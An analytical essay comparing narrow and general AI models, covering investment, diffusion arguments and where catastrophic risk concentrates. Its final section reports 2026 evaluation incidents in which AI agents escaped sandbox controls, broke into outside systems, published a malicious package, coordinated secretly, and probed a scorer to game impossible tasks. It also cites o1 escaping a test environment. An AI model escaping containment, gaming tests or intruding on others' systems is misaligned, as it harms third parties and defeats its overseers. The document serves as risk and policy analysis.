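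Outside money was essential to Anthropic in 2024, when customers paid for about a ninth of its costs. Some of this money came from companies that earn a lot from narrow models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, has committed up to $40 billion, and that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Both companies also sell cloud computing, so we can't attribute all of this investment to narrow models. Much of the money will go back to them, since Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's over seven to ten years.

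By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs. If that continues, a fall in narrow-model profits would slow Anthropic less than it would have in 2024. It could still make it harder for the company to raise money for new data centres, because its commitments to build them far exceed its current income.

These figures are also a rough test of whether narrow and general models substitute for each other. Meta's revenue was $13.4 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Anthropic's was $15.1 billion higher in the first half. Spending on both kinds of model is growing, so neither seems to be taking much business from the other. But the two companies mostly sell different things, so we wouldn't expect much substitution. A better test would look at customers who could do the same job with either kind of model, such as banks choosing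 how to investigate suspicious payments.

It's hard to tell how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents. Its best-known agent is Claude Code, which developers can delegate programming tasks to. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, the product reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. PitchBook (2026) also gives the $2.5 billion figure, and both firms write for investors. Anthropic earned about $3.42 billion in the second half of 2025, or $6.84 billion at an annual rate, which suggests Claude Code accounted for roughly 15% of its revenue that November. The true share was probably a little lower, because revenue was growing quickly and had likely passed the half-year average by then.

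The share for all agents was probably higher than 15%. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for usage, and some of them run their own agents on its models. If the bank built its fraud agent on Claude, Anthropic would record the income as ordinary usage.

Charging by use also gives Anthropic a reason to favour agents, since an agent that works for an hour uses far more computing than a single answer. Falling prices weaken this incentive. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*), so customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for its revenue to stay the same. Cheaper agents should also make narrow models a weaker substitute, at least where the agent does better work.

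This revenue is consistent with section 12 of Drexler's report, where he claims that buyers have little need for a system with open-ended goals. Someone who asks Claude Code to fix a bug is buying a bounded service, even though an agent provides it. Anthropic's sales don't show how many customers want a system with open-ended goals.

Unlike a fraud model, a general agent can also create value by helping to build its successor. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Since April, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Customer prices probably overstate the cost to Anthropic, and a company about to sell shares has an incentive to describe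 its product as useful. But if the effect is real, a dollar spent on agents also raises the return on later dollars. In the software company example, the agents' second and third blocks would then be worth more than the table shows. Anthropic warns that using AI to build AI could be a considerable safety risk.

### Giving up general agents

Some people argue that if narrow models provide much of the benefit of AI, society could do without general agents and not lose much. Benjamin M., writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people don't try to shift investment into narrower systems, or specifically regulate general-purpose and agentic ones, since those are supposed to be the source of the dangerous abilities. A reply pointed him to Branwen's essay. Drexler's advice is milder. He would build services first and use them to keep any later AGI agents under control.

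Suppose a country gets $400 billion a year in benefits from AI. Narrow models provide $300 billion, general models that do bounded tasks provide $60 billion, and general agents provide $40 billion. A ban on agents would cost at most $40 billion a year, or 10% of the benefits. If people could do half of the agents' work with other tools, the ban would cost at most $20 billion. A stricter rule that allowed only narrow models could cost up to $100 billion, because it would also ban bounded services such as translation by a language model.

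If the country also estimates that a disaster involving agents would cost $10 trillion, a $20 billion ban is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. This method only suits disasters a country could recover from, since nobody can put a sensible price on a permanent loss of human control.

Cost estimates based on today's benefits can soon be out of date. If the value of agents doubled every year for four years, the same ban would cost $320 billion a year and would have to lower the chance of disaster by 3.2 percentage points to break even. The value of narrow models could meanwhile grow by 10% a year and still reach $439 billion. The large value of narrow models therefore supports the policy today but is a poor guide to what the policy would cost later.

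A company that sells an agent keeps the income but shares the risk with everyone else. Firms may therefore build agents even when the country would be better off without them, so persuading firms that narrow tools are useful won't be enough to stop them. Ngo warns against relying on global coordination to stop people from building unbounded agents, because it is difficult and people are generally bad at it. Firms do sometimes hold back on their own. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), though delaying a product is much easier than giving it up for good.

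A rule would also need to define what it forbids. Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A limit on the range of tasks a system can perform would be easier to check than a limit on how open-ended its goals are, but it would forbid more harmless uses.

Another objection is that a developer may not be able to keep a general model just a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Yudkowsky and Soares add that laboratories are making their systems agentic on purpose, because users want it and it makes business sense. Their argument about training is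 relevant to a policy that allows powerful language models but forbids agents, but it hardly applies to a fraud-detection model trained only on payments.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a different risk of promoting language models as tools while restricting agents. Excellent planning tools could create an overhang, a stock of unused ability that an agent could exploit immediately if someone eventually built one anyway. The post also considers the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents arrive while they are still fairly weak. Most narrow models, such as ad rankers, would add little to this overhang because they are not much use for planning. A narrow model that designs proteins could add more.

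A policy that only promotes narrow tools could send more money to agents. In the software company example, the $30 million budget covered two blocks of agents and one of narrow models. If the government paid for the narrow block, the company would have $10 million left over. It would expect a return of $12 million from a third block of agents and $11 million from a second block of narrow models, so it would choose agents, and the subsidy would raise its spending on them by half. To avoid this, the government could pay only for narrow projects beyond those the company already planned, or it could tax agents until their third block returned less than $11 million.

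## Old models in use as evidence that AI spreads slowly

A company can put most of its new money into general agents and still run its daily business on models that are ten years old. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat this lag as evidence about diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and institutions. They think AI will take decades to spread, as electricity did, and that its harms will mostly arrive with its use. Unlike Drexler's argument, theirs doesn't require specialised models to have lasting advantages. It works even if the old models are worse, as long as firms are slow to replace them.

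### From invention to adaptation

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the process by which adoption grows. Diffusion sometimes also requires firms to reorganise and laws and social norms to change.

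Narayanan now divides the last part differently, into early adoption and adaptation. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether it helps professionals | Systems that are capable but unreliable |
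| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for one person or team | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power, they kept the old layout and gained little. The gains came after they rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, that adaptation to AI has not really started, even in software engineering.

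Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when researchers develop it. If so, the speed of research would matter less than it seems to, and society would have many chances to intervene.

Old models still used in hospitals and courts could be evidence that AI diffuses slowly, but they cannot show that risk has to wait for diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept something close to this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and doubt their safety argument, since the two hardly overlap. Their safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI systems under control without first making sure that the systems share human goals.

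### The fifty applications

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from old models is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them. Courts use such predictions to decide whether to release defendants, and insurers use them to set prices. According to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, most of these systems use simple regression, a decades-old technique that adds up a few weighted facts about a person. Few use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none use transformers, the design behind large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely because complex models are harder to test for safety.

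The list comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, among them Narayanan. They found 47 potential applications in 387 sources, including the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from one machine-learning conference, and Kaggle contests and datasets. An application qualified if it had a real-world example, a Kaggle contest or dataset, or a mention in an academic paper as a possible use, so some of the 47 may never have been used.

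Wang and colleagues collected the list in March 2022 and revised it in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. No court or insurer could have done much with a large language model by then, so the list can show only that these fields were slow to adopt older kinds of machine learning.

The study's purpose was to argue that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. Its description of how the researchers sorted the applications doesn't mention model type, so the claim that most are regressions rests on the later essay, which gives no count. At least one of the study's eight detailed cases is an exception, since Facebook said it used random forests to predict suicide risk.

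A bigger problem is that using an old method doesn't always mean an institution is behind. Wang and colleagues report that FICO tried more complex models, found them only slightly better than regression, and kept regression because people could interpret it. They also cite research on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. A simple model that used two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. An institution that keeps an old method because the newer one adds almost nothing would probably make the same choice in thirty years, however much AI had improved by then.

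The ECB's banks chose gradient boosting, which is more complex than regression, for credit scoring, but not language models. So at least one highly regulated field has moved past regression where a newer method seemed worth it. Slow diffusion may partly explain why the banks left out language models, along with their reported concerns about cost and trustworthiness.

### Epic's sepsis model

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why diffusion should be slow is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, released it in 2017. The company claimed that the tool had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. When researchers tested the tool independently in 2021,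 its AUC was 0.63.

The tool raised alerts for 6,971 of the 38,455 hospital patients in that study. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis, so it caught about 840 of roughly 2,550. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor blame the sepsis model's failure on errors that are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the model was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

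But according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version of the model was a penalised regression, which belongs to the same family as the simple models on the list of 50. A regression can also use a carelessly chosen, misleading input, so the example supports careful testing of every model, but it does little to explain why hospitals would avoid newer methods in particular.

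Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. Results also varied a lot from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that other outside tests of the first version gave scores from 0.47 to 0.83, and TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 in a review of studies up to August 2025.

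The case is odd evidence that AI spreads slowly, because the tool spread fast. Wang and colleagues write that hundreds of US hospitals deployed it within about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety puts extremely strong limits on how quickly AI spreads in high-stakes work. Yet hospitals installed this model widely before outside researchers had shown that it worked well, perhaps because it came with the record software they already used.

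Epic's second sepsis model, from November 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees that each hospital trains on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUC scores of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, though most of the model's alerts were still false and its results still varied between hospitals. So within a few years, the hospitals that switched had replaced one narrow model with another that used a newer method.

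### Stock and flow

Most surveys of narrow models describe all the models firms have installed, rather than the ones they install each year. The installed mix changes slowly even if firms suddenly start installing different models.

Suppose a country's banks run 1,000 models, all narrow, and each year they replace 5% of all their models, chosen at random, with general models. After one year, 950 narrow models remain. After five years the narrow share is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and after ten years it is about 60%. Narrow models would stay in the majority for more than 13 years after banks stopped installing them.

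| Models replaced each year | Replacements that are general | Still narrow after 5 years | Still narrow after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | Half | 89% | 80% |
| 5% | All | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | All | 33% | 11% |

If a survey found that 85% of models in use were narrow, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how often firms replace their models. Firms might replace models slowly and have bought only general ones for the past three years, or they might replace models faster and still buy mostly narrow ones.

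We can apply this to the ten ECB banks that used AI for credit scoring, none of which used generative AI for it. We assume that each bank has one credit model and a 5% chance of replacing it each year. If half of all replacements over the previous three years had been with general models, about 93% of banks would still have a narrow model, and the chance that all ten did would be about 48%. If no bank ever chose a general model, that chance would be 100%. So finding only narrow models at all ten banks is only about twice as likely if banks never choose general models as it is if they choose them half the time.

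Data on new deployments are more informative than data on models already in use, and some of them favour narrow models. For example, the FDA's device list and the number of ranking models on Instagram are both still growing. But a new entry on the FDA's list may reflect a design choice made several years earlier, so even the list's growth is somewhat out of date as evidence.

These are also flows into hospitals and apps. Spending on data centres by Meta and other companies is a flow too, and much of it is going into general models that no hospital has installed. Banks could have a 5% replacement rate even if a new frontier system came out every few months.

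### What adoption figures count

Surveys of people and firms can give a more current picture than counts of installed models, but AI can look widespread or marginal depending on whether they measure how many people use it or how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

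In their later guide, they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the ability spreads only as fast as people start to use it. They point to "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. O'Reilly reports that Narayanan cited daily figures of under 1% for free users and under 7% for paying users in an interview.

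The same example also shows how quickly such a barrier can disappear. According to the guide, use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. People didn't need decades to learn anything, because the product made the choice for them. This doesn't refute the argument about adaptation, since reorganising a hospital is much harder than removing a menu. But people can make little use of an ability simply because the product is badly designed.

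The main US data series on AI use by firms comes from a Census Bureau survey. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, writing in August 2026, show that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both percentages are based on the same survey question. The Bureau had earlier asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, then widened the question to cover any business function. A plumbing firm that used a chatbot only to write its adverts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Anyone who joins the two series will see a jump in adoption that comes partly from the change in wording.

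A rise of four points in eight months is half a point a month, and at that rate half of US firms would be using AI by about spring 2031. That is much faster than electricity spread through factories, but using AI in the survey's sense is much easier than electrifying a factory. A firm can answer yes because one employee uses a chatbot or because it uses a fraud score, since the Bureau's definition of AI includes machine learning in general. The survey therefore doesn't show how many firms use narrow models, how many use general ones, or what they let either kind do.

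In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, because adoption is rising quickly but the economic effects, which they expect only after adaptation, haven't followed yet. However, the firms judged AI's effect on their profits themselves, and few of them can separate it from other influences that year.

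Narayanan gives another reason why firms might hold back. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy on tasks rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same result each time and failing in ways that people can repair. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people.

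Banks' need for reliability explains their use of narrow models better than slow diffusion does. Card payments are high-stakes and need automatic decisions, so a bank gives up generality and keeps its narrow fraud-scoring model. An investigator can use a general model on a difficult case because a person still makes the decision. If the reliability of general models catches up with their accuracy, banks will lose this reason to keep narrow ones, and the change could be quick or slow depending on how often they replace their models.

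### Developers as the first users

The biggest problem with the claim that AI becomes risky only once it is widely used is that AI developers use their own systems first. A laboratory doesn't need to persuade a hospital or a regulator, retrain a cautious workforce or replace thirty-year-old software. It can give a new agent access to its code and computers as soon as the agent is ready, months before any customer sees it. Suppose a laboratory starts using a system in January and sells it in September, and the average bank connects it to real payments four years later. A survey of banks would not show typical use of the system until almost five years after the laboratory began relying on it.

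Some people go further and expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that automation will expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that developers may soon be able to build a system that can develop its own successor. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Clark puts the chance of reaching this point by 2028 at 60%.

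The developers' own figures show rapid adoption. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, which already writes most of the company's code, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

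These numbers all come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. According to Help Net Security (2026), a person still had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Even so, Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while the share of US firms reporting AI use in the Census series rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Anthropic's measure was also much stricter, since a firm could count in the Census series with a single chatbot user.

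Heavy internal use of AI doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it to customers, and thinks that writing the code was only about a third of the job. If AI made that third ten times faster, the whole job would be about 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding couldn't make it more than 1.5 times faster. Similarly, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

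There is little sign yet that the models themselves are improving faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. But most of the rise in Claude's share of research happened after February 2026, so any effect on released models may not have had time to show up.

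Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the ability more directly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases can't settle much, but they fit Narayanan's prediction that AI will improve fastest at work whose results people can easily check, such as making a model run faster, and will lag at work that requires judgement about what is worth trying.

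### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay said little about self-improvement. In the guide, they reply that self-improvement is central to his view but not to theirs. They think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, in institutions, physical experiments and other people, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A footnote adds that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

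Narayanan gave a fuller answer in his 2026 keynote. He says he takes the companies' plans seriously, but that "self-improvement" could mean anything from software that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the good ones, which has existed for years, to a replacement for the worldwide community of AI researchers. He also distinguishes self-improvement from human-like AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none implies any of the others. A superintelligent system with an idea for a cancer drug would still need clinical trials with thousands of patients, which often take 10 to 15 years.

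His position has shifted a little. The guide claims that the framework holds even if AI systems improve themselves, while the keynote claims that it holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones.

The reply about outside obstacles is convincing for benefits. Curing a disease or reorganising a factory requires many people to cooperate, so a better model isn't enough. Harm often requires less cooperation. An AI system can break into computers whose owners never adopted it. The evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents in a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Some harms do face physical obstacles. Making a biological weapon, for example, still requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The clinical-trial example therefore shows that some effects of AI will be slow, but not which dangerous ones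 will be.

A laboratory's use of its own agent is itself a deployment, so the principle that risks arise from deployment still holds. But it is much less reassuring, because deployment was supposed to pass through the slow stages of products, surveys and institutional change, and internal use skips nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, in which a control failure by an obscure deployer lets an agent escape and copy itself. They treat it as misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people want, and rely on controls such as giving each system the minimum access it needs, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit.

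Those controls would work in a laboratory as well as in a bank, if the laboratory used them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage their use, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But while customers can punish a bank whose agent freezes the wrong accounts, they can't easily punish a laboratory for giving loose permissions to an agent they have never heard of. A regulator who accepted the whole diffusion argument would therefore still have reason to ask what developers let their unreleased systems do.

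## The argument that catastrophic risk sits in a few frontier systems

Many people who work on extreme risks from AI assume that a few frontier systems matter more than the many thousands of models in banks, hospitals and apps. A regulator who asks what developers let their unreleased systems do makes the same assumption. If they are right, those thousands of other models have almost no bearing on the chance of a catastrophe, however long they stay in use.

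### What a catastrophe would take

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold for catastrophe at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An AI system that caused this on its own would need broad capability, because a plan on that scale involves many kinds of work, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and obtaining money. It would also need to plan over many steps, recover from setbacks and have ways to affect the world outside its own computer.

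The bank's fraud model has none of these. At worst, its bad scores could lose the bank a lot of money or block thousands of honest customers. The bank's general agent has a little of each, and a frontier agent with access to its developer's code and computers has much more. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier system. According to the concentration argument, very few systems therefore meet all three requirements, and the number of narrow models doesn't matter because each lacks at least one.

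The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists similar conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system would need the right capabilities and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. The danger would also depend on how critical its surroundings are (a power grid, for example), the channels it can act through and its permissions.

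The argument is weaker when a person supplies the plan. Chin classes biological and chemical weapons as a misuse risk, in which someone with harmful intentions gets help from a capable model. The model might then need only one dangerous skill, which a specialised model could have.

The number of dangerous systems may also grow, because a model keeps its abilities after newer ones overtake it. If ten systems a year became capable of causing a catastrophe and none went out of use, there would be fifty after five years. Better defences could make the older ones less dangerous. But developers can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

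### Where reports and laws draw the line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy and environmental effects. Narrow models are mostly missing from the 2026 edition because they fall outside its scope, so their absence is not a finding that they are safe.

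Laws draw a similar line using the amount of computing that went into training, which they count in operations, such as one addition or multiplication. These thresholds are now in force in the European Union and California:

| Law | Who is covered | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
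| California's SB 53 | Developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Publish information about each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, stricter tier | The same developers, if their revenue passed $500 million in the previous year | January 2026 | Also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk, including from their own internal use |

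EU law presumes that a model above its threshold has "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate general-purpose models below the threshold. The law uses the phrase to mean a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whereas in finance it usually means the risk that linked institutions fail together.

Lawmakers like to base thresholds on computing because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is a rough guide to danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, or from letting a model do more computing when it answers. California counts later training toward its threshold, but not the computing a model does while answering. A model below the threshold could therefore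 be more capable than one above it.

Both laws exclude narrow models of any size. The EU test applies only to general-purpose models, and California's definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Meta's ad-ranking model, which has about a trillion parameters, would fall outside both laws even if its training had used 10²⁶ operations. The laws therefore start from the concentration argument, so the small number of models they cover is not evidence for it.

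They also set different thresholds for a catastrophe. Chin has millions of deaths in mind, while SB 53 counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, as long as it involves a frontier model. Narrow software can cause harm on the scale SB 53 describes. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program that wrongly pushed the nose down contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The program didn't use machine learning, but a narrow model in its place could have caused the same harm.

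### A million narrow models and ten frontier systems

To illustrate the concentration argument with invented numbers, suppose that a million narrow models are in use, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that ten frontier systems each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

- The narrow models together add 1,000,000 × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million a year.
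- The frontier systems together add 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand a year.

The ten frontier systems account for 99.9% of the total. One more of them would add as much risk as another hundred million narrow models, and doubling the long tail would raise the total by only about a thousandth of its value. This result is fairly sturdy, but some changes to the assumptions overturn it:

| Change to the assumptions | Narrow models, yearly risk | Frontier systems, yearly risk | Narrow share of the total |
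|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten million narrow models | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Each narrow model has a one-in-a-billion risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Each frontier system has a one-in-ten-million risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Fifty of the narrow models have a one-in-100,000 risk each | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

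A good safety record can't confirm the one-in-a-trillion figure. If a million narrow models ran for ten years without a catastrophe, that would be ten million model-years. By a standard rule of thumb, when nothing has happened in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. With each model-year as a trial, that limit is three in ten million, which is 300,000 times the figure in the sum. Support for the low figure has to come from knowing how the models work. A fraud score returns a number between 0 and 1, and it is hard to think of how that could kill millions of people.

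The frontier figure is based on an even smaller record. Ten systems over three years make 30 system-years, so the same rule would only put the yearly risk per system below about 10%. Estimates much higher or lower than one in ten thousand rely on arguments about what such systems could do and how well developers control them.

Adding up each system's chance of causing a catastrophe gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one does, whether or not they fail independently. If all ten frontier systems had the same flaw and always failed together, that chance would fall to one in ten thousand, though ten failures at once would be worse than one. More importantly, the sum leaves out harm that can't be traced to any single system. One example is correlated failures across high-stakes uses, which *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett,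 Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists as a possible route to catastrophe.

The other assumption is that no single narrow model poses a high risk. In the last row of the table, fifty risky models out of a million are enough to account for a third of the total risk. Chin mentions a contrary view that ranks the risk of peripheral systems and "savant software" above hypothetical risks from superintelligence.

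### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards used in its products. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

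Agents began to get past the controls and reach the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

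Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

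Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI never set up such a check.

Wijk and colleagues describe limits to their investigation. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

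OpenAI had warnings. In May, agents had used the same internal service to leave each other notes. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service. It shut the service down and made changes, but tests resumed two days later. OpenAI noticed the new activity on July 19, eleven days after agents had reached the internet.

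Anthropic then went through its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, writes that a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped to run the tests, had left the internet connection open. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access. In the third case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

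| Tester | Systems | Stage | Connection to the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing, some safeguards off | Agents got past the controls | Break-in at Hugging Face, access to other outside accounts |
| Anthropic and a partner | Claude models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one | Testing, cyber safeguards off | Left open by mistake | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
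| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 | Testing, cyber safeguards off | Given on purpose | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

In one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it within an hour. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. The models behaved differently after the same kind of mistake by the testers.

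### What the incidents support

All of the systems were general models at or near the frontier, running as agents. The incidents are therefore direct evidence that some frontier systems can already combine technical skill, planning and reach. At OpenAI the agents also divided up the work, with one assigning hundreds of tasks to others. Fraud-scoring and ad-ranking models could not do anything like this.

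They also happened in testing, before customers had used the research model, which is some evidence against the view that risk arises mainly at deployment. The EU's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the laboratory may never trigger them, though California's stricter tier covers internal use.

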